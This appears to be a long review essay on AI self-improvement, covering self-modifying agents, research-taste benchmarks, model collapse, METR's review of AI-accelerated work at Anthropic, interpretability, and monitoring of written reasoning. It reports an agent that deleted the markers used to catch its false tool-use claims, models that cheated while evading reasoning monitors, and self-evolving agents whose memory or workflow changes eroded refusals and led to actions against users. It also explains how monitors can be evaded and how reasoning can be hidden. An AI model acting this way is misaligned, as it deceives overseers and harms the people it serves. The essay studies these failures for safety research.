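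A second benchmark, Polyglot, shows a weakness of selecting agents by test scores. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was about a third smaller, probably in part because the highest score among many agents tends to include some good luck.

Zhang and colleagues also report a case in which the score rose without the intended improvement. They asked the system to fix a fault in which agents claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when they had not. The scoring software detected these false claims by searching for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, so the software could no longer find the fault. People could see what had happened because the archive kept the agent's code. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the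 agent had become more honest.

The system could not change the language model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for keeping and choosing agents. Other systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could help it avoid discarding an agent whose benefits take several generations to appear, but it does not make the benchmarks more accurate.

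### Choosing experiments

A researcher has to decide which experiment to run before any test can show whether it was worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models exercise this judgment, using eight new research tasks on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist harmful prompts.

The model under test describes an experiment, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next and continues until it has used 40 hours on one high-end processor or 120 hours have passed. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The researchers compared the models with the best human attempt.

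Their main measure is how much computing the two sides need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needs / processor hours the model needs

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would take about 17 hours to match a result that took the expert 40. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, had doubled only every 14.6 months and had not accelerated.

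During these runs, the models could see a score for every solution, so they still had a good way to check their work after each experiment. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score and did not tell the models how scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

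Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. This difference is some evidence that models are getting better at making their own checks. Both models could still learn from outside data and experiments, so they were not relying on their own judgment alone.

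Experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely repeated an experiment. This matters over a long project because each change is another chance to mistake random variation for progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's score without running it. Repeating the last score as the prediction gave an error of 0.608, and random variation prevents the error from falling below about 0.211. The best models closed half the gap between those two figures. A model that closed most of it could skip many experiments, which would leave its overseers with fewer results to look at.

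The models' ideas were not very original. An AI reviewer labeled 540 of their solutions and found none with an essential component that was new to the research literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this result does not show that the models were less original than people. But the benchmark provides little evidence about the kind of discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope for. The tasks were also easy to score. People chose every problem, so Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure the ability to choose one worth solving.

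### Learning from unchecked output

A learner with no checker could train on whatever it wrote. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tried this with a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

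One cause is that rare things disappear. Suppose 1% of sentences mention a rare disease, and each new model learns from 100 sentences written by the last. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Once a generation of models misses the disease, later ones can't learn about it. Real datasets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer things. Models also make small errors, which the next generation learns as if they were correct.

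The decline was much smaller when Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, they compared replacing the data in each round with adding new data to everything that came before:

replacing: error after n rounds = n × error after the first round

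adding: error after any number of rounds ≤ π²/6 × error after the first round

After 100 rounds of training on its own output, a learner that replaces its old data each round has 100 times the original error, while one that adds the new data to the old has at most about 1.64 times. Language models showed a similar pattern. This limits how much worse a learner can get, but it doesn't show that the learner will improve.

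*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed in theory and in experiments that selecting among generated examples can prevent collapse even when the verifier makes mistakes. This agrees with Pope's condition that a judge must be better than chance but need not be perfect. It also helps explain why the Absolute Zero model, which trained on its own tasks but got the answers from Python, did not collapse.

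These experiments therefore show only that repeatedly learning from self-generated data fails without selection, which Byrnes and Pope would both expect. Shumailov's small model didn't evaluate its output, so its collapse is weak evidence about a learner that gets better at judging its own work with practice.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most important case outside the laboratory is an AI company that uses its models to build better ones. On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit METR published its assessment of whether Anthropic's use of its own models in this way was speeding up its research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Anthropic invited METR, which does not accept payment for such work. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal test scores, computing use and staffing,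 and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains the main public evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

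The estimate also depends on the choice of models. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible, but outsiders can't test them.

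METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said that this was uncertain and that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled, for example, AI would have raised it from 1 to about 1.8, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2.

Readers cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers go faster. METR told readers which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

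Anthropic also judged its own progress. Its public report in August said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version estimated a speedup of just under 2x but called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

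Staff estimates are even harder to interpret. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly because previous research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra (2026) also shows, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, how personal speed could rise much more than the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

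Models improve through better methods and through more computing. Suppose each contributed half of the old pace, and computing continued to grow as before. To double the total from 1 to 2, better methods would have to contribute 1.5 instead of 0.5, or three times as much. Researchers also need computing to test their ideas, so Cotra uses a simple formula in which labor and computing for experiments matter equally:

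research output = √(labor × computing for experiments)

Tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and perhaps ten now, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the employees' 12, but the formula is very rough and the polls are weak evidence, so their agreement adds little support to either.

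The assessment is strong evidence that AI can speed up research, though the exact rate is uncertain. It is less informative about whether AI can judge research. One employee told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, but now tried many more ideas. In that example, AI supplies labor, while people still have the ideas and interpret the results. Staff did describe early signs of more autonomous work in parts of model training. This may become harder to track, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

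### Byrnes's claim after 2025

In 2025, Byrnes claimed that released AI models largely lacked generation, selection and accumulation. That was reasonable for the models of the time but already too strong for AI as a whole. AlphaGo Zero had combined all three in Go eight years earlier, and Absolute Zero and the Darwin Gödel Machine did so for code later in 2025. Byrnes acknowledged the Go example, which relied on a perfect checker.

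The claim about selection is now out of date for research with fast, clear results. Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts, and limited tests with hidden scores suggest that it keeps some of this ability without the checker. Accumulation has changed less. The models in TasteVal could build on earlier results within a run, but their weights did not change, so each new run began with the same model. At Anthropic, lessons can pass from one model to the next, but people still supervise the process and approve the results.

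| System | Where the verdicts came from | What people still contributed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | The rules, the search method and the learning algorithm |
| AI that proves theorems in Lean | The proof checker | Axioms, earlier mathematics and, usually, the problem |
| Absolute Zero | Python | A pretrained model, three kinds of task, the reward formula and filters |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding benchmarks | A pretrained model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing agents |
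| Models in TasteVal | Experiments and test scores | Pretrained models, research problems, data and scoring |
| Anthropic's research | Experiments, benchmarks and staff | Goals, many of the ideas, supervision and final approval |

None of these systems shows that a learner can make open-ended progress by relying on its own discernment. A version of Byrnes's locked building could test this. Researchers would give a language model a branch of mathematics to develop and let it keep changing its weights. It would receive no new human text, no feedback from a proof checker, and no guidance on which ideas to keep. At intervals, the researchers would translate a random sample of its results into Lean and check them, without telling the model the results. They would also give it hidden problems that the original model had failed to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts.

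Two other copies would serve as comparisons, one receiving Lean's verdicts and the other keeping results at random. If the isolated model kept solving more of the hidden problems over many rounds and the random copy did not, the improvement would have to come from the isolated model's own judgment. This would contradict Byrnes's prediction that language models in this position would pile up errors. If the isolated model got worse, he would be right about that model, but another design might still succeed.

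Mathematics is a favorable place to test whether a learner can judge its own work, because contradictions expose many mistakes. In a similar economics experiment, the learner could forecast events that happen after its last contact with the outside world. Accurate forecasts would be much stronger evidence than success in mathematics that learners can work without a checker in the fields where people most need to know whether to believe them.

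## Can the builders read what was learned?

If people could read what a system had learned, they would not have to take its conclusions on trust in fields like economics, where outside checks are slow. Six conditions can prevent this:

- The learned content is too large to study.
- It uses concepts that people lack.
- The system's reasoning is not in words.
- Training rewards explanations that look good, whether or not they are true.
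- The content changes faster than people can study it.
- A machine found the learning rule, so people may not understand that either.

These conditions can occur separately. For example, the weights of a finished chess program no longer change, but they may contain ideas that no chess player has had.

### Millions of neurons

The time needed to analyze long text was a serious obstacle in 2025. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which Anthropic published that year, reported that researchers needed a few hours to understand the circuits (groups of connected units) they could see at work on a prompt of only tens of words. At a rate of three hours per 50 words, 5,000 words of reasoning would take 300 hours, or seven and a half 40-hour weeks.

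A neuron is one of a network's simple arithmetic units, and its activation is the number it produces. For years, reading a network one neuron at a time seemed hopeless. One well-known neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If so, people have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. They usually train a second network to approximate the first, then study the approximation.

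In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread this evidence. They had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. When Cammarata added later design improvements without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things together.

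Cammarata also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many poles that seemed to mix different jobs had a simple history. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain those letters.

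Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. Goodfire's business also depends on interpretability, so evidence from elsewhere is valuable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some from work done at Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the same contribution to each. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

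Facts were more spread out. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This is good evidence that the parts are easier to read than researchers had thought, but there are still many of them. In a network with a million neurons, 2% to 4% of the poles would leave 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that only a few neurons matter at a time. Keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

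*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured the same thing in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Someone tracing a single word would therefore have more neurons to examine in a larger model.

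Software can do much of this reading. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons and then tested whether the descriptions predicted when the neurons would fire. People can check a sample of such descriptions, which is much easier than writing them all.

### From parts to behavior

The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that one original aim of interpretability research was to anticipate unexpected behavior. Being able to read a system's parts does not guarantee that its builders can predict what it will do. Samuel could read every weight in his checkers program, but he could not foresee how it would beat him.

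Overseers can learn how a network responds to a particular input by running a copy. They need to understand the network to know how it would behave in situations they have not thought of. Knowing that one neuron adds "John" and another responds to passwords would not tell them whether a model would break into an account if its employer asked. That depends on how thousands of neurons work together, perhaps in circumstances that never came up in training.

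Neurons have already helped with narrower questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Comparing the neurons of a modified model with those of the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. But researchers had planted these behaviors, so the auditor's task was easier than looking for a fault that might not exist.

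A more impressive result concerns "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Someone who only asked the model questions would have seen wrong answers and might have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but looking inside the model showed that the knowledge might come back.

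Anthropic's interpretability team no longer treats a complete account of a network's mechanisms as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions. Overseers should not expect a complete account soon, though the change in priorities doesn't show that one is impossible.

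### AlphaZero's chess concepts

Even a complete list of a network's parts would be hard to use if the parts represented concepts people don't have. Byrnes's comparison with a data dump of Magnus Carlsen's brain understates this difficulty in one way, because Carlsen shares most of his chess concepts with other players. AlphaZero learned without studying human games and became stronger than any human, so it may have found ideas that nobody has taught.

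Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to people. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, meaning a weighted combination of them that rises when the concept is present. Their method had three main steps:

1. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it considered and rejected. A mathematical search then looked for a direction, using as few activations as possible, that was consistently higher in the preferred lines.
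2. They checked whether the direction was new. If activations from human games could account for it as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games, they discarded it.
3. They checked whether another learner could pick it up. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly expressed the concept, then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in other such positions.

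*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, because a network has so many possible directions.

In an experiment, four grandmasters chose moves in positions that expressed the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then tried positions they had not seen. All four scored higher on the new positions than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

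This is encouraging but limited evidence. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to score higher or lower the second time, all four would still improve with a probability of:

(1/2)⁴ ≈ 6%

Practice with this type of puzzle could also explain some of the improvement. A larger experiment could give other grandmasters the same amount of practice with unrelated positions.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions of the concepts, so a player may get better at finding AlphaZero's moves without being able to say what they have in common. The method also throws away any concept that a weaker network can't learn, so it shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they can't. A chess player can check an unfamiliar move with a computer, but a central banker who learned an AI's new concept of inflation would have no similar way to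 check it.

Results from another chess network are more worrying. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts, such as control of the center, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's playing strength. This shows that the deeper layers do not represent these concepts clearly, though they may still contain others that people could learn.

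### Why written reasoning can reveal intentions

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text gives overseers an unusual opportunity, because an automated monitor can read it, flag signs of bad intentions, and block an action before the model takes it.

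Their argument starts with the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. Suppose there are 60 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. A calculation of 600 steps, each depending on the last, would need at least ten passes through the stack, with written text carrying the results between them.

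Models learn to write from human text, so people can usually understand what models write. Training mainly rewards final answers, so a model that would lose reward for telling a user it planned to cheat may lose nothing for writing the plan in its reasoning. Models have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving.

A model may also write out reasoning that it could have done without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues consider this less reliable, because the model could stop writing it out. They also warn that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. For example, an AI that already controls the switches at a power station does not need a long plan to turn one off.

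They describe four developments that could make the text less informative:

- Developers may do much more training that rewards only results, so that the text drifts away from ordinary language.
- They may reward the reasoning itself for being short, polite or free of worrying content.
- They may put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give reassuring answers may also make its reasoning more reassuring.
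- They may adopt new designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything.

Showing users the reasoning would let more people spot problems, but it would also give companies a commercial reason to make the reasoning look harmless.

### Measurements of written reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning made monitoring more effective.

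How much can a model do without writing anything? Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability. This time had roughly doubled every year since 2019. If the trend continued, it would reach an hour in:

log₂(60/3) ≈ 4.3 years

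Three minutes is enough time to think of a lie but probably not to plan a complicated theft, so monitoring should work best against elaborate plans. Redwood Research describes its measure as a lower bound on how much reasoning a model could hide from a monitor.

Developers can lose some of their visibility into how models reason even if the models still reason in text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

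A model can also use meaningless text to help it compute. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models fixed sequences of irrelevant tokens before they answered. Leading models used these tokens to do useful computation that left no readable trace. Since the tokens are the same whatever the model computes, they can't carry results from the network's last layers back to its first. They let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't replace written text in a long calculation where each step depends on the last.

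A model may need to write out its reasoning and still leave out what a monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on difficult questions that the model could answer only by writing out its reasoning. This undermines a simple inference from the transformer argument, that reasoning a model has to write out will show what a monitor needs to see. Similarly, a doctor may need to write down a calculation to get a dose right, but may not mention the sales bonus that influenced the choice of drug.

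### Reasoning in hidden states

Some researchers are building models that reason without words. At each step, such a model feeds a list of internal numbers, called a hidden state, back into itself instead of choosing a token. A hidden state can carry much more information than a token. Choosing one of 100,000 possible tokens conveys at most about 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold up to 64,000 bits, although a model would not use all of it. This is one way learners could find the better languages of thought that Silver and Sutton hope for.

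Overseers would have to read the hidden states directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes two approaches. A probe is a small classifier that tests a network's activations for one property, such as deception. A verbalizer is meant to translate the hidden states into text. People have to know what they want to find before they can use a probe. A verbalizer might reveal something unexpected, but it could also produce a plausible account of reasoning that never took place.

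Researchers can test these methods by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the methods detect that the model relied on it. The researchers know which questions contained hints, so they can check the answers. When the paper appeared, it was unclear whether either method could recover what people learn from written reasoning.

Outsiders may not know how a company's model reasons. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests giving qualified evaluators information about the model's design, so they can check whether it still has to write out complex reasoning. Some companies have given METR access to their models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share design information highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worries about leaks.

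### Training for good-looking explanations

When a monitor finds evidence of cheating in a model's reasoning, developers may want to punish the model for writing it. If they do, the model may cheat as often as before but stop mentioning it. This can resemble the result of punishing an AI for the lies it gets caught telling, which Byrnes described.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure and then tried to repair it. They trained a small model to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs did not work. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheats.

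To repair the model, they rewarded reasoning that helped predict its output. The model made several attempts at each problem, and each attempt received this reward:

reward = (1/length of output) × log [P(output given its own reasoning) / average P(output given the reasoning from each attempt)]

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to the output. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 given the reasoning that led to it and 0.1 given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.275, or about 1.07. If the probability were 0.3 given the reasoning from any of the four attempts, the reward would be 0, because the choice of reasoning would not affect the output's probability.

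The method gives the model no information about what monitors look for, so it does not directly train the model to evade a particular monitor. It also limits how much the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning can change. This discourages the model from inventing a private code, such as using "check the edges" to mean "cheat".

After this training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheats, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on changes, it caught 54.5% but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other programs. If 100 programs out of 1,000 were cheats, the limited version would produce about 37 correct alarms and 35 false ones, while the unlimited version would produce about 55 correct alarms and 181 false ones. Simply rewarding longer reasoning raised the share of cheats caught to only 3.9%.

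In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason more briefly, which also made its reasoning less informative. On a set of difficult science questions, their method recovered 56% of the lost informativeness while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%.

These results show that developers can undo part of the damage. But the monitor in the programming experiment still missed more than 60% of the cheats, and Anwar and colleagues say that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not selectively hide its reasoning. Text can also predict an output without explaining it. If a model wrote "I will approve the loan" before approving it, a reader could predict the output but would learn nothing about the model's reasons. In the experiment on shorter reasoning, however, an AI judge found that the text covered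 more of the steps after the repair, so the improvement was not only in predictability.

Monitors that read internal activations can have the same problem, since a model may learn to fool a probe that developers use in training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports a case in which this did not happen. The company used a probe to train a model not to make up facts, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, so training could not change the activations the probe read. After up to billions of tokens of training, the probe could still detect made-up facts in the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using separate sets of tools for training and testing, so that the evidence that a model behaves well does not come only from a tool that shaped it.

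### Descriptions that go out of date

An accurate description of a neuron may not stay accurate. Goodfire calls change over time perhaps the most difficult problem in interpretability, because the meanings of a network's parts drift during training and tools made for an earlier version may stop working. If 2% of descriptions became wrong each week and nobody corrected them, the share still right after a year would be:

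0.98⁵² ≈ 35%

The real rate could be much lower. Shone and Dunlap found that when developers trained finished models further, the models reused functions their neurons already had. This suggests descriptions can stay accurate through a short period of extra training. The finding is weaker evidence about a learner that runs for years and keeps forming new concepts.

Inspectors could save copies of the model and study those, but a careful study of a copy saved in January might not be finished until June. They could instead look at each change as it happens. In an example from Goodfire, a model trains on text that solves mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. An ordinary update would make the model better at mathematics and also more likely to talk like a pirate. The company breaks the update into parts with readable labels, which would let developers keep the improvement in mathematics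 and reject the pirate talk.

Simply blocking the pirate part does not work, because the network learns it another way. Goodfire says other methods can prevent this, though so far they work for relatively simple behaviors. In a fast continual learner, software would have to read the updates, and it could reject only changes whose labels it could interpret. A new concept would be the hardest change to label and might also be the most important.

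### Learning rules that no person wrote

When learned content is unreadable, people can at least study the algorithm that produced it. Byrnes expects this to remain true, because researchers are good at designing learning algorithms and automated searches for new ones are slow and expensive. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* gives two examples of how little such searches have contributed. One search for a better network design, whose result fits in a single diagram, found only 385 bits of information. That is about as much as 48 characters of text, whereas a trained network's weights may contain billions of bits. The other search, AutoML-Zero, relied on automated search more than any other project he knew of. It discovered a program of effectively 16 lines, which its researchers easily understood.

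A DeepMind paper in *Nature* weakens this argument. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, including David Silver, had a machine find the rule by which other AI agents learn. A rule like Q-learning fits on one line, and people decided what its estimates mean. In DeepMind's system, a neural network did much of that work:

1. An agent plays a game. As well as probabilities for its moves, it produces sets of numbers that have no assigned meaning.
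2. A second network looks at the agent's outputs and rewards, and sets targets for what the agent should have produced.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to get closer to those targets.
4. An outer procedure, which people wrote, adjusts the second network so that the agents it trains earn more reward.

The discovered rule did better than all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and better than several leading rules on tests that played no part in its discovery. Byrnes had argued that if automated search were the best way to find learning algorithms, projects that relied on it would be producing more of the most impressive results. This is one such result, and the rule consists of a network's weights instead of 16 readable lines.

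People still understood a good deal about the system. They had written the outer procedure and decided what kind of rule it could find. The researchers also studied the agents and learned that some of the unlabeled numbers tended to change before important events, such as rewards. The experiments used games and other simulated tasks, so they do not show that machine-discovered rules will replace human ones everywhere. But overseers can no longer assume Byrnes's claim that people can read the learning algorithm, because whether it holds now depends on what developers choose to build.

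An AI could also write a new learning algorithm as ordinary code. People could in principle read it, but they already struggle to keep up with the amount of code that AI writes. A compact rule found by automated search might be easier to study than thousands of lines of code, if people could work out what it did.

### Tests of successful inspection

To show that inspection has worked, inspectors should predict something they could not have predicted without it, since a convincing description isn't enough. A result they did not help produce should then show whether they were right.

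| Condition | What people can still inspect | Test that would show inspection had worked |
|---|---|---|
| The content is too large | Individual neurons, and circuits for selected prompts | Inspectors predict how switching off certain neurons will change the model's behavior on new prompts |
| It uses unfamiliar concepts | Examples that strongly express a concept | People who study the examples do better on new cases than people who spend the same time on unrelated examples |
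| The reasoning is not in words | Hidden states, actions and results | Inspectors detect reliance on planted hints as well as they could from written reasoning |
| Training rewards good-looking explanations | Internal activations, and behavior on hidden tests | A monitor that played no part in training catches cheating that the hidden tests confirm |
| The content changes too fast | Saved copies and individual updates | Descriptions written for an earlier version correctly predict what the current one does |
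| A machine found the learning rule | The outer procedure, and small learners that use the rule | Inspectors predict what a new learner will and will not learn before its training starts |

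## Do intended motives survive further learning?

People who cannot read what a system has learned can still test whether it behaves as well as it did before. They cannot observe its motives directly, so they measure behavior that good motives should lead to, such as refusing a harmful request or admitting that a task is impossible. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on AI agents that change themselves as they work. They call a change "misevolution" if it goes in an unintended direction and leads to bad results.

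### Agents that change themselves

Shao and colleagues studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it divides up a task and combines the results). Nobody reviewed the changes as they happened. In most experiments, the researchers compared the agent's behavior before and after these changes.

The systems whose weights changed included the Absolute Zero models, which practice on coding problems they set themselves. All the models became less safe on the researchers' tests, even when the practice material contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers tested two models every ten steps during a 200-step run, and safety declined gradually in both. Another agent learned to use a computer by practicing on its own failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterward it followed the instructions and clicked on the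 sites.

A short round of safety training afterward raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Some of the models were base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, so they had little safety training to lose. Part of their decline in safety may only mean that they got better at doing whatever they were asked.

Memory had large effects on behavior without any change to the weights. One coding agent worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%.

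In another experiment, the researchers wrote histories for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which past actions had earned good feedback. Seven leading models handled a new request in each case. The models never acted against the interests of the user or the business without the histories, but did so 71.8% of the time on average with them. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the figure is not an estimate of how often agents would go wrong with memories formed from their own experience.

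A customer service agent built up its own memories over 100 simulated rounds. Its behavior on ten test requests stayed steady until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

To test workflow, software spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organize an agent's work on ordinary coding problems. The best version made three separate attempts and combined them into one answer. It refused only 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.3% for the original. This looks like a large change of character, but the model was the same. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the agent used any answer that was not one, it would refuse only when all three attempts did:

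0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is only a rough guide, because attempts at the same request are not really independent. But it shows that a reasonable rule for choosing the most complete answer can remove most refusals without changing what the model is inclined to do.

Simple reminders helped a little. Shao and colleagues told the agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide for themselves. They told the agent with the new workflow to consider safety when combining answers.

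| What had changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coding strategies | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Histories of past feedback | Actions against someone's interests | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

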